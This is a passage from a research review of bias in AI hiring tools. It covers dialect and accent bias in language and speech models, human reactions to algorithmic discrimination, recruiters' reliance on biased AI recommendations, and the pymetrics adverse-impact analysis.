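The best-known evidence on dialect comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like without mentioning race. The models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. When asked directly about Black people, they gave much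 more positive answers. Training on human feedback had improved the answers to direct questions without removing the prejudice against the dialect. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* describes this as a revival of outdated stereotypes.

The models in that study are now old, and guessing a writer's job from a few sentences differs from scoring an interview. The study is still relevant because it shows how a model could treat candidates with distinctively Black names well in an audit but mark down Black applicants who speak in dialect.

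*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) presents a benchmark for testing whether models penalize subtler features of style, such as hedging, in hiring evaluations. If women or people from some cultures say "I think" more often, a system that treats the phrase as a lack of confidence will lower their scores without using any information about gender or culture. Whether this is discrimination depends partly on the job, because sounding certain may matter in sales but is a poor measure of someone's ability to repair machines.

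A transcript removes accent, but some newer AI interviewers send the audio directly to a language model. *VIBE* (2026) tested whether such models' open-ended answers change with the speaker's accent. The size of the change varied greatly between models. On one task, the bias score was 27.4 for a model called DeSTA and 3.0 for the least affected model. On the least affected task, DeSTA scored 5.1. An employer therefore needs to test the model it uses on the specific task it assigns.

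Accent and gender can also have a combined effect. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), another study of models that process speech, responses to women with Eastern European accents had an average helpfulness rating of 3.15, compared with 3.62 for women with southern British accents. Responses to men with Eastern European accents were rated more helpful than those to women with the same accent, but for American and southern British accents, responses to women were rated higher. A test that averaged over accents could miss the disadvantage for Eastern European women. A language model produced these ratings, and human judges' ratings differed more between accents.

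### Errors in speech recognition

If the interviewer works from a transcript, accent can still affect an applicant through the speech-recognition software. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by the word error rate:

Word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

Suppose an applicant says, "I managed a team of eight for two years," and the software transcribes it as, "I manage a team of ate for two years." Two of the nine words are wrong, an error rate of 22%. This rate weights every word equally, so omitting "not" counts the same as omitting "the", even though omitting "not" reverses the meaning.

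In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on a system for handling emergency calls in the Caribbean. Stanford News (2020) warned that such errors could harm people's careers, for example in automated job interviews.

Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but not equally for everyone. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English. All performed reliably on mainstream American English, but the gap between it and minority accents did not consistently shrink over time. The error rate for a minority accent was sometimes higher in a newer generation of systems than in an older one, by as much as 65 percentage points. An employer that upgrades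 its software could therefore make interviews worse for some applicants without noticing.

Figures from interview products are rare. The AI Incident Database carries a press report on research by Natalie Sheard, who studied AI hiring systems in Australia. One vendor put its average error rate below 10% for English speakers in the United States and between 12% and 22% for non-native speakers from other countries, with the highest rate for speakers from China. In a 400-word answer, those rates mean fewer than 40 errors for the average American speaker and about 88 for the average speaker from China. Only 6% of the vendor's training data on job applicants came from Australia or New Zealand. People Sheard interviewed also worried about applicants whose disabilities affect their speech. Someone who stammers may face an additional problem if the system treats a long pause as the end of an answer.

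Better data can reduce these errors. *TRIDENT* cites work on Jamaican Patois in which a large version of the speech-recognition model Whisper had an error rate of 89%, while a smaller version that the researchers trained further on Patois had an error rate of 30%. That is still too high for an interview, but it suggests that the errors come more from the training data than from any inherent difficulty in the speech.

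Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) warns that transcription errors can lead to biased hiring, though how often they do is less clear. A language model can often work out from context that a transcribed "ate" means "eight", but it is less likely to recover the misheard name of a product or a former employer. If it can't, it may give the answer a lower score or ask the applicant to repeat herself, which uses up time that another applicant spends describing her experience. One applicant would then get a worse interview even though the model followed the same rule for both.

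A vendor could measure the effect of speech recognition errors by scoring the same interviews twice, once from the automatic transcript and once from a human-corrected one. If the corrections raised non-native speakers' scores more than native speakers', the difference would show how much the errors had disadvantaged non-native speakers.

### Whether follow-up questions differ

An AI interviewer could transcribe everyone perfectly and still ask some groups harder or less useful questions. Outside hiring, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) gave two models the same prompts with different descriptions of the user. Each model was equally likely to answer every user, but the quality of the interaction varied with the user's identity, and the pattern differed between the models.

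Meo's *Detecting a desperate treatment of genders in job interviews* is the most direct test in hiring, but it is small. It presents 60 interviews in Italian for technical jobs, with ChatGPT as the recruiter. The same young man played all the candidates, half of them women and half men. ChatGPT never asked about marriage or children, and it asked women and men about technical skills at similar rates (23 and 25 out of 30).

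Meo emphasizes several smaller differences. Ten men but four women were asked how they "manage" things such as stress or deadlines. Three women and no men were asked hypothetical technical questions, such as how they would handle messy data, which Meo interprets as doubt about women's practical experience. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own (p is about 0.13 and 0.24), and Meo compared many kinds of question, which makes chance differences more likely. A study would need about 70 interviews per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for "manage".

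The man who played the candidates also knew which gender he was playing. If he answered differently as a woman, ChatGPT may have been responding to his answers rather than to the candidate's gender.

The recruiter's gender made a larger difference than the candidate's. ChatGPT hired about 20 of 30 candidates without conditions when it played a male recruiter, and about 10 of 30 when it played a female one (p ≈ 0.02). This comparison is also one of many, but it supports the concern that giving an AI interviewer an identity could change its behaviour as well as its appearance. An employer that chose a female persona to put applicants at ease might get a stricter interviewer.

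Vendors have run larger tests, but these were not designed to detect differences in follow-up questions. Eightfold's *Rethinking interviews* describes a test in which the company's AI interviewer interviewed 275 invented candidates twice, with the signals of gender changed the second time. Another test did the same for race with a further 275 pairs. The average score changed from 3.90 to 3.92 in the gender test and from 3.90 to 3.93 in the race test. Eightfold concludes that the questions were also materially unchanged.

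But its averages compare original profiles with altered ones, not women with men. If some changes turned men into women and others did the reverse, a bias against women would lower some altered scores and raise others, and the average might hardly change. The same problem affects the comparison for race, which involved four groups. The measures of question quality cover whether the interviewer asked the planned questions and whether its questions were clear and accurate. An interviewer could do well on all of them and still question one group more sceptically. Every interview also followed a fixed plan, which left less room for differences.

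Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) reports a later audit by an outside firm, BABL AI, based on Eightfold's own tests. The system asks a follow-up question when it classifies an answer as incomplete, but the audit compares final scores, not how often each group received follow-ups. To test for racial bias, Eightfold used a language model to simulate candidates with different names. This method can detect whether the system responds to names, but not whether it responds to accents or to real differences in how people speak. The audit did not cover disability or national origin, the characteristics most closely connected with speech-recognition errors.

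Researchers could run a better test by taking real interviews and stopping each one just after an answer. They would give the AI interviewer the same conversation many times, changing only the candidate's name or the dialect of the answers, and compare the questions it asks next. They could count how often it asks for more detail and have raters judge its tone. Because the rest of the conversation would be the same, any reliable difference would come from the name or dialect. No one appears to have published such a test of a commercial AI interviewer.

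A test that stops after one question would miss differences that build up over a whole interview. Measuring those differences would require candidates who can respond, and simulated candidates may not respond as people do. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compared simulated and real participants in research interviews conducted by AI. Simulated participants tended to say directly when a question made them uncomfortable, which led the interviewer to move on. Real people more often kept answering and complained in a survey afterwards, so a test with simulated applicants could underestimate how long an AI interviewer would press a real one.

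## How people respond to a system that stereotypes

When an AI interviewer treats a group unfairly, the result depends partly on how people react. An applicant may lose confidence or decide not to apply, an onlooker may or may not object, and a recruiter may correct the system's recommendation or pass it on. CASA suggests that all of them will react much as they would to a prejudiced person. But people could also give a machine's stereotype less weight than a person's because they doubt that software can be prejudiced, or more weight because they think software is objective.

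Telling these possibilities apart requires comparing the machine with a person who does the same thing, and most experiments on the subject lack that comparison.

### Applicants whom a machine mishears

In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023), Wenzel and colleagues studied how speech-recognition errors affect the person speaking. They drew on research into microaggressions, small everyday slights that remind people of a stereotype about their group. People of color in the United States often report that white people ignore them, misunderstand them or ask them to repeat themselves because of how they speak. Citing CASA, Wenzel and colleagues predicted that a voice assistant's errors would affect Black users as such slights from people do.

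The 108 participants, half of them Black and half white, all used voice technology regularly. During a video call, each made 14 requests to what they thought was a new voice assistant but was actually a researcher playing prepared answers in a synthetic voice that resembled a white American woman's. For half the participants, chosen at random, the assistant got five requests wrong. It set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30, for example, and played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's. For the other half, it got one wrong. The errors did not depend on race, so the assistant itself did not discriminate.

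Black participants rated the error-prone assistant 4.46 on average and the more accurate one 5.30, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. White participants' ratings did not differ significantly (5.06 for the error-prone assistant and 4.77 for the more accurate one). By a rough calculation, the effect of the extra errors on ratings was 1.1 points more negative for Black participants than for white participants (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.8). Black participants who experienced more errors also felt more self-conscious, were in a worse mood, and had lower self-esteem, both as individuals and as members of their group. White participants' individual self-esteem fell too, but by less.

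CASA predicts this pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that users are judging the company that built the assistant, not treating the assistant as a rude person. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites interviews and surveys in which African American users said they felt speech recognition was not designed for them, which is a judgment about the company. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give everyone the same errors but tell half of them that a person was listening. Wenzel and colleagues suggest varying the assistant's apparent race as well. If errors hurt Black users less when the assistant sounded Black, that would be evidence of a social response.

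In a job interview, the self-consciousness may matter more than the low ratings. Wenzel and colleagues cite research showing that reminders of a negative stereotype use up mental capacity. An applicant needs that capacity to answer questions, so an error could garble one answer and also weaken the next. Their experiment did not test this, because nothing depended on how well participants spoke.

The study also used errors that participants could hear. An AI interviewer may continue from a faulty transcript without revealing the mistake, which would spare the applicant's feelings but leave her unable to correct it. When an interviewer has to ask again, the wording could help. Wenzel and colleagues cite an experiment in which users responded better to an assistant that took the blame for a mistake than to one that said, "Sorry, I didn't get that," though the experiment did not compare racial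 groups.

### Whether expected bias deters applicants

Applicants can also react to a biased system before they encounter it. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) cites research by Ip and by Awad and colleagues in which women, including qualified ones, were less likely to apply if they knew that a hiring algorithm might be biased. Correcting the algorithm closed the gender gap in applications for a competitive quantitative job. In a related experiment in *Aversion to hiring algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022), workers chose an algorithm over a human manager more often when they knew that the algorithm ignored gender.

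These results can be explained without assuming that people respond socially to machines. A woman who avoids a biased algorithm is responding to her lower chance of getting the job, just as she might avoid an employer with a biased manager.

Most applicants, however, know only that an employer uses AI, not whether the AI is biased. Irlenbusch and colleagues tested the effect of this limited knowledge on 1,191 people in Britain. Each candidate did timed arithmetic and wrote a short application about their motivation, strategy and performance. They then decided whether to apply under four arrangements: a human evaluator, GPT-4o, a human who saw GPT-4o's score, and GPT-4o with access to the human's score.

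Candidates who applied earned £16 if they ranked first in a group of four and nothing otherwise, while those who did not apply earned a guaranteed £4. A candidate who cared only about average earnings should therefore have applied if she thought she had more than a 25% chance of ranking first (0.25 × £16 = £4).

| Who evaluated the application | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
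| Human only | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| Human with GPT-4o's advice | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o with a human's advice | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o only | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Both women and men applied significantly less often when GPT-4o alone evaluated them than when a human did. Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that the effect was stronger for women, but the declines differ by only 1.4 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published p-values gives a margin of error on that difference of almost 5 points in either direction.

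Irlenbusch and colleagues' claim that women who dislike competition were the candidates most deterred by AI and least likely to apply is also doubtful. They identified people who dislike competition by an earlier choice to be paid a fixed amount per correct answer instead of entering a tournament. When GPT-4o was the only evaluator, 19.2% of the women in this group applied, compared with 15.8% of the men, whose application rate had also fallen slightly more.

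These women had the most to lose by not applying, because GPT-4o gave them better evaluations than any other group, yet they underestimated their chances. The researchers could observe this because they had every application scored, including those of people who decided not to apply, which an employer would never see.

The experiment gives little sign that women avoided GPT-4o because they expected it to stereotype them. Half the candidates knew that the evaluator would see their gender, and the other half knew it would not. This made no difference to whether women or men applied. A general distrust of AI assessment seems a better explanation, although some women may have expected their writing to reveal their gender anyway.

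In a field study of real applicants for technology jobs, however, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that AI assessment encouraged women to complete their applications. According to Irlenbusch and colleagues, it could more than double the share of women among the top applicants. The results may differ because women expected different treatment from the human evaluators. Women applying to technology firms have reason to expect prejudice from human assessors, whereas an anonymous online evaluator of arithmetic skills may seem less threatening. Irlenbusch and colleagues also cite a study in which women's preference for an algorithm grew when the human alternative was a man. An employer therefore can't predict how women will react to an AI interviewer without knowing who they expect would interview them otherwise.

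### Onlookers and moral outrage

People who are not victims of discrimination can still complain, boycott a company or support a lawsuit. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies testing whether such bystanders are less inclined to object when a machine discriminates. Participants read about discrimination in hiring. In a typical study, a technology company hired almost no women because the screener of its applications had systematically rated women lower. Half the participants read that the screener was a human-resources specialist, and the other half read that it was an algorithm.

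The table gives some of the results. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

| Judgement | People analysed | Algorithm | Human | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screener was objective (0–100) | 230 | 51 | 25 | 1.04 |
| The screener's motive was prejudice (0–100) | 230 | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| The screener discriminated (0–100) | 230 | 80 | 89 | 0.41 |
| Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 770 | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
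| Outrage among Norwegian technology workers (1–7) | 155 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 0.34 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination (0–100) | 225 | 49 | 67 | 0.61 |

The main result on outrage was not significant in the original sample of 240 (p = 0.098), so the researchers recruited more people until they had about 800. Adding participants after a non-significant result makes a false positive more likely. But the final p-value was below 0.001, and five further experiments found the same effect for discrimination by race, age and gender, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect may be smaller than the table suggests, because effect sizes in those experiments ranged from 0.26 to 0.80, and the lowest came from the largest and most representative sample, 1,503 people in Britain.

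Bigman and colleagues argue that people feel less outrage at an algorithm than at a person because they attribute less prejudice to it. In their statistical analysis, differences in perceived prejudice accounted for the whole gap in outrage. They tested this explanation more directly by varying what people knew about the algorithm's makers. Average outrage was 5.9 out of 7 for a human screener and 5.5 for an algorithm. Outrage at the algorithm rose to 5.8 when it came from a company known for treating women badly, and fell to 5.0 when it came from a company run by women and known for equal pay. Participants may partly have been expressing their opinion of the two companies, but the result suggests that an algorithm can provoke as much anger as a person if people think human prejudice is behind it.

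Blaming an algorithm may not protect an employer's reputation either. Another study measured participants' outrage at a company before and after they learned of the discrimination. Beforehand, they were angrier with a company that used an algorithm (24 out of 100) than with one that used a human (11). Afterward, outrage rose less for the company that used an algorithm but still reached 65, compared with 60 for the other company, a difference that was not significant.

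These experiments do compare a machine with a person, and they suggest that people respond to a machine's stereotyping, but less strongly than to a person's. The questions about prejudice included whether the screener disliked women. People who regarded an algorithm as a mere tool should have answered close to zero, but the average was above the midpoint.

The results don't refute CASA, which concerns automatic reactions during an encounter. Participants here read a story as onlookers and gave considered opinions, which Nass and Moon would expect to differ from their behaviour. In the large British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, but the difference among women was smaller and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). If women do react more equally to the two, the people most likely to excuse the algorithm are those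 it does not harm.

Even so, a reluctance to see prejudice in software could help explain why real applicants in the Philippines reported less gender discrimination after AI interviews. Familiarity with AI may strengthen this reluctance. Among the Norwegian technology workers, the gap in outrage was largest for those who said they knew the most about it.

People may see a humanlike interviewer as more capable of prejudice without getting angrier at it. Bigman and colleagues described the same algorithm to 737 people as either a calculating tool or something like a person, with tastes and opinions. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100 but left outrage unchanged at 52. They suggest that people also tend to trust humanlike machines more and forgive them more readily, which offset the effect of the perceived prejudice.

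### People who hear a stereotype from a chatbot

If human likeness increases trust, it could also make a stereotype more believable. *Stereo-Typing*, a conference poster by Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment with 990 people on the false claim that men outperform women in mathematics. Women believed the claim more when the chatbot showed a typing animation (p < 0.001). The animation also made the chatbot seem more human, which helped explain the effect statistically.

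The team's later paper, *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Reinforce the Credibility of a Sexist Stereotype*, reports a narrower effect. In two preregistered experiments on 2,065 US adults, lifelike features made a chatbot's sexist claim seem more accurate to politically conservative women, but not to liberal women or conservative men. Conservative women found the lifelike chatbot more human and trustworthy, and these perceptions again partly explained the effect.

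The two findings are compatible. Suppose a third of the women in a sample are conservative, and lifelike features raise their belief by 9 points on a 100-point scale but do not change the other women's. The average for all women would rise by 3 points, and a report that did not separate women by politics would show this as an effect on women in general.

The restriction of the result to conservative women could also come from dividing people into smaller groups, so it needs a direct test of the difference between the groups. The team speculates that conservative women are more inclined to accept sexist claims and also feel a threat to their identity as women, and that the two combine.

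The typing animation is an interesting cue for CASA because it has no bearing on whether the chatbot is right. If it makes a claim more believable, that fits CASA's view that small social cues can change how people respond. A response limited to one political group fits less well, since CASA describes a tendency that people in general are supposed to share. Because the experiments compared more and less lifelike chatbots, they can't show whether a chatbot's stereotype is more persuasive than a person's.

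An AI interviewer is more likely to suggest that a female applicant might be happier in a less technical role than to say that women are bad at mathematics. She would have some reason to believe the suggestion, because the interviewer appears to have information about both the job and her answers. An interviewer with a voice or face is far more lifelike than a typing animation, but whether this would make the suggestion more persuasive is an open question. The effect on conservative women is at most a reason to test it.

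### Recruiters who receive biased recommendations

Employers often rely on human review to catch a system's mistakes. An article from the University of Washington cites a survey in which 80% of organizations that used AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. That review can protect applicants from a biased system only if the reviewers resist its bias.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to a hiring system that stereotypes. They asked 528 people in the United States to screen candidates for 16 jobs, half well paid, such as sales engineer, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the five candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the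 participant's group. Candidates' names and their memberships in student and cultural associations indicated their race.

A separate group of people had given these four candidates' work histories similarly good ratings. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In every remaining round, the participant had therefore picked three of the four qualified candidates, two from one racial group and one from the other.

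Participants made their first selection without AI. In three further rounds, in random order, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had set in advance. Neutral recommendations favoured one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased recommendations favoured both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased recommendations either matched the preference for white candidates that three real language models had shown in a simulation, or reversed it.

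The table compares how often the recommendations favoured white candidates with how often participants chose two white candidates and one non-white one.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: participants | Poorly paid jobs: AI | Poorly paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
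| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from them. When the bias was severe, participants resisted a little but still favoured the recommended group 85% to 91% of the time. They followed the recommendations whichever group the AI favoured, which suggests that they were not using it as an excuse for their own prejudices.

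These percentages describe which group got two of the three places, so they need converting to show what happened to individual candidates. With severe bias towards white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants chose two white candidates in 90.4% of rounds and one in the other 9.6%:

White candidates' selection rate = (0.904 × 2 + 0.096 × 1) / 2 = 95.2%

Non-white candidates' selection rate = (0.904 × 1 + 0.096 × 2) / 2 = 54.8%

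The impact ratio is 0.58 (54.8 / 95.2), well below the common warning level of 0.8. With moderate bias towards white candidates, it is 0.71. Neither figure could have fallen below 0.5, because participants had to choose at least one person from each group. The ratio could fall below 0.5 for an employer with only one place to fill.

The design made the recommendations easy to follow. All four candidates were about equally good, so participants could agree with the AI without choosing a much worse candidate, and those who could not decide could use its recommendation to break the tie. Participants also received a fixed payment and could no longer see the résumés after four minutes. They might have resisted more if the AI had favoured a noticeably weaker candidate or if they had been going to work with the person they chose. But recruiters face similar time pressure, and the top candidates in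 a large pile of applications are often about equally good.

The participants were also not professional recruiters, although many had a little experience of hiring or managing people. In an exploratory analysis, this experience did not predict their decisions. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic recommendations influenced recruiters more than they admitted, so professional experience may not protect them much from this influence.

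The supposed AI's biased recommendations clearly influenced participants in this experiment. A human colleague's might have influenced them just as much, but the experiment did not test this. The influence also does not look like a social response in CASA's sense, since the supposed AI only supplied recommendations and did not hold a conversation. Trust in a tool would be enough to explain the result. Adding a voice or face to the same recommendations would show whether social cues increase their influence.

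### Noticing a bias, and taking a test first

The recommendations still influenced participants who rated them as poor. When the AI severely favoured non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they were without AI.

The direction of the bias also mattered. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched common stereotypes, with white men in well-paid jobs and other men in poorly paid ones, changed decisions by 4% on average. Severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49.3%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognize a familiar kind of discrimination more easily. They also cite a German study in which people relied less on an AI's recommendations once they noticed the bias.

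If that explanation is right, employers that use current models may have trouble noticing bias in them. Most of the recent models in Gao and colleagues' audit leaned slightly towards Black and female candidates, a direction that reviewers may not be looking for. These leanings were also much smaller than the ones in this experiment, which would make them even harder to spot in individual decisions.

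About half the participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories, such as "white" with "high status". Faster sorting indicates a stronger association, and some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first led participants to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job up to 13% more often. For example, they favoured Black candidates more often for well-paid jobs.

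The order of the tasks changed the difference between well-paid and poorly paid jobs (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The University of Washington article describes the effect as a 13% drop in bias, which is more definite than the data support. The experiment also does not clearly show that the test made people less dependent on the AI. The test may instead have shifted their choices away from stereotypes regardless of what the AI recommended.

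Test scores did not predict participants' decisions, so if the test had an effect, it may have been by reminding participants of racial stereotypes or revealing what the researchers were studying. A reminder could also help an employer, but its effect would probably fade over months of routine screening. An employer would need to track its recruiters' decisions for some time after the training to see whether it does.

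### Human review in practice

Participants in the screening experiment saw every résumé, but recruiters may have less information. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) spent September to December 2025 interviewing 22 US recruiting professionals who used generative AI at work. The recruiters generally believed they made the final decisions, but they also described using AI to define job qualifications, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarize what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues call the technology an "invisible architect" because it shapes the information on which recruiters base their decisions.

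A selective summary is harder to resist than a recommendation. A recruiter can disagree with "not recommended," but if a summary leaves out a candidate's best example, she won't know unless she goes back to the recording.

Many of the recruiters also felt they had little choice about using AI, because managers wanted them to and they needed to keep up with applicants who used it. The recruiters reported only small gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues see a risk that recruiters, especially junior ones, will lose the skills they need to check the system's work. Some recruiters distrusted AI-written applications so much that they relied on an overall feeling about a candidate, which could bring back the personal biases that employers hoped to remove.

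The researchers found most of these participants by contacting 560 people, so those who agreed may have had unusually strong opinions. The interviews are good evidence of how recruiters see their work, but they can't measure how many decisions AI changed.

Human judgement can still improve on a system's output. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching a database, AI matching candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. In the screening experiment, people also chose fairly when they worked without AI.

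But human assessors are not always fairer than the software. In the experiments by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, human evaluators rated women lower until they saw the AI's scores. Encouraging reviewers to overrule a system may also lead to worse hires. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite research finding that managers who overruled an older, non-AI screening tool tended to hire less productive workers. An employer therefore needs to know whether its reviewers or its software are more biased, and in which direction, before it can expect human review to help.

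An employer can check how a system influences reviewers by having them score candidates before they see its assessment. In an experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, human evaluators gave their own scores first, then saw GPT-4o's and could revise. Recording all of these scores could show an employer how often reviewers disagreed with the system, how often they changed their minds, and whether those changes helped or harmed particular groups. However, a person has to assess each candidate independently, which removes much of the time saving that led the employer to use AI. Applying the procedure to a random sample of candidates would take less time and could still reveal a consistent pattern.

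## Records from deployed hiring systems and the courts

Employers and software vendors hold records of how hiring systems have treated millions of real applicants, but they rarely let outsiders see them. One exception is pymetrics, which screened applicants with online games and gave its records to university researchers. Outsiders can also obtain such records through lawsuits, and some laws now require employers to publish or keep them.

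### The pymetrics records

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, submitted by 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion.

Each applicant played 12 or 16 short games that measured traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a role, pymetrics trained it to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already did that job from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5. It declined to recommend 41.8% of applications on average. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because a position attracted about 2,400 applications and nobody could have reviewed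 them all, but they did not see the employers' final decisions.

The tool was not a conversational language model. It had no voice or face and asked no questions, so the records contain no evidence about how applicants respond to an AI interviewer or whether the interviewer treats applicants differently during a conversation.

The researchers used the US test for adverse impact, which requires a group's impact ratio to be below 0.8 and its difference from the most-selected group to be statistically significant. They applied the test separately to every position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, and corrected for the number of positions tested.

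| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | Share of the group's applications that lost a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 3.8% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The last column estimates how many more applications pymetrics would have recommended if, in the affected positions, it had selected the group at the same rate as the most-selected group. The total for Black and Asian applicants together is about 41,000.

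The 26% and 15% figures include every application to a position with a disparity, even the many that pymetrics recommended, so they do not mean that a quarter of Black applicants lost a job because of their race. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports them as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one affected position was 30.7%.

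### Why an audit of the same tool found nothing wrong

When the researchers pooled all the positions, the disparities seemed to disappear. Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applications and 58.3% of white ones, an impact ratio of 0.90. The same product passed an audit for New York City's law on hiring software. That audit, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), pooled records from 2022 and gave a ratio of 0.915 for Black applicants.

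In an interview with Smith (2026), published in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the study's lead authors, suggests that disparities in opposite directions cancelled out, as in the earlier example of nursing and engineering jobs. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants.

Pooling can also hide a disparity that runs in the same direction everywhere. Suppose a finance job recommends 40% of white applicants and 28% of Black ones, while a warehouse job recommends 80% and 56%. The impact ratio is 0.70 for both jobs. If four-fifths of the white applicants want the finance job and four-fifths of the Black applicants want the warehouse job, the pooled rates are:

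White applicants: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%

Black applicants: 0.2 × 28% + 0.8 × 56% = 50.4%

Black applicants now appear to do slightly better, although they are at a disadvantage in both jobs. The paper does not show how much of the real difference arose this way. Either way, the analysis by position is more informative, because people apply for particular jobs and US guidelines also call for assessing adverse impact job by job.

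Adverse impact does not prove stereotyping, because Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of who was suitable and could not tell whether the games predicted success at work. Bana guesses that the games picked up behaviour that differs between racial groups, and that the employees used to train the models were not very diverse, but she stresses that the study has no causal evidence.

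Only 40% of applicants stated their race. The most common city in the data was London, so some of the positions that failed the American test were probably not subject to American law.

Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). Harver describes its tools as "fair and unbiased" in a public summary of one of BABL AI's audits. BABL AI's 2023 report is more cautious, and certifying the model as "bias-free" is outside its scope.

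### Rejection by one employer after another

Bommasani and colleagues also examined whether the same people kept being rejected. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, only about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, compared with roughly one in 6,000 by the same calculation, though that 4% is only about 21 people. Repeated rejection was also more common than under the paper's own chance baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate.

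This is partly because Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against the applicant at several companies. Also, 42 of its models served more than one employer, so someone who applied to two employers sharing a model received the same score from both.

The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which 83,000 fictitious applications were sent to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection in that experiment was no more common than chance would predict, which they took as a sign that the excess might come from relying on a single vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the invented applicants were about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and even unconnected employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack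 of data on applicants' quality limits this finding. A fairer test would follow real people who applied to employers using different vendors.

They also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But to reduce their risk of total rejection below 0.1%, applicants would have needed to apply to 25 positions similar to the ones they had chosen, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

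Several of these lessons apply to AI interviews, although the exact rates do not. Disparities can arise even when a system never receives applicants' names. A vendor's average can hide disparities in individual jobs. Applicants may also be rejected repeatedly if many employers use the same AI interviewer, particularly if they share its scores. A language model whose scores vary from run to run, as GPT-6 Luna's did, might leave fewer applicants rejected by every employer, but only because chance would affect the decisions.

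### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software also concerns repeated rejection. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs he was qualified for. Some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

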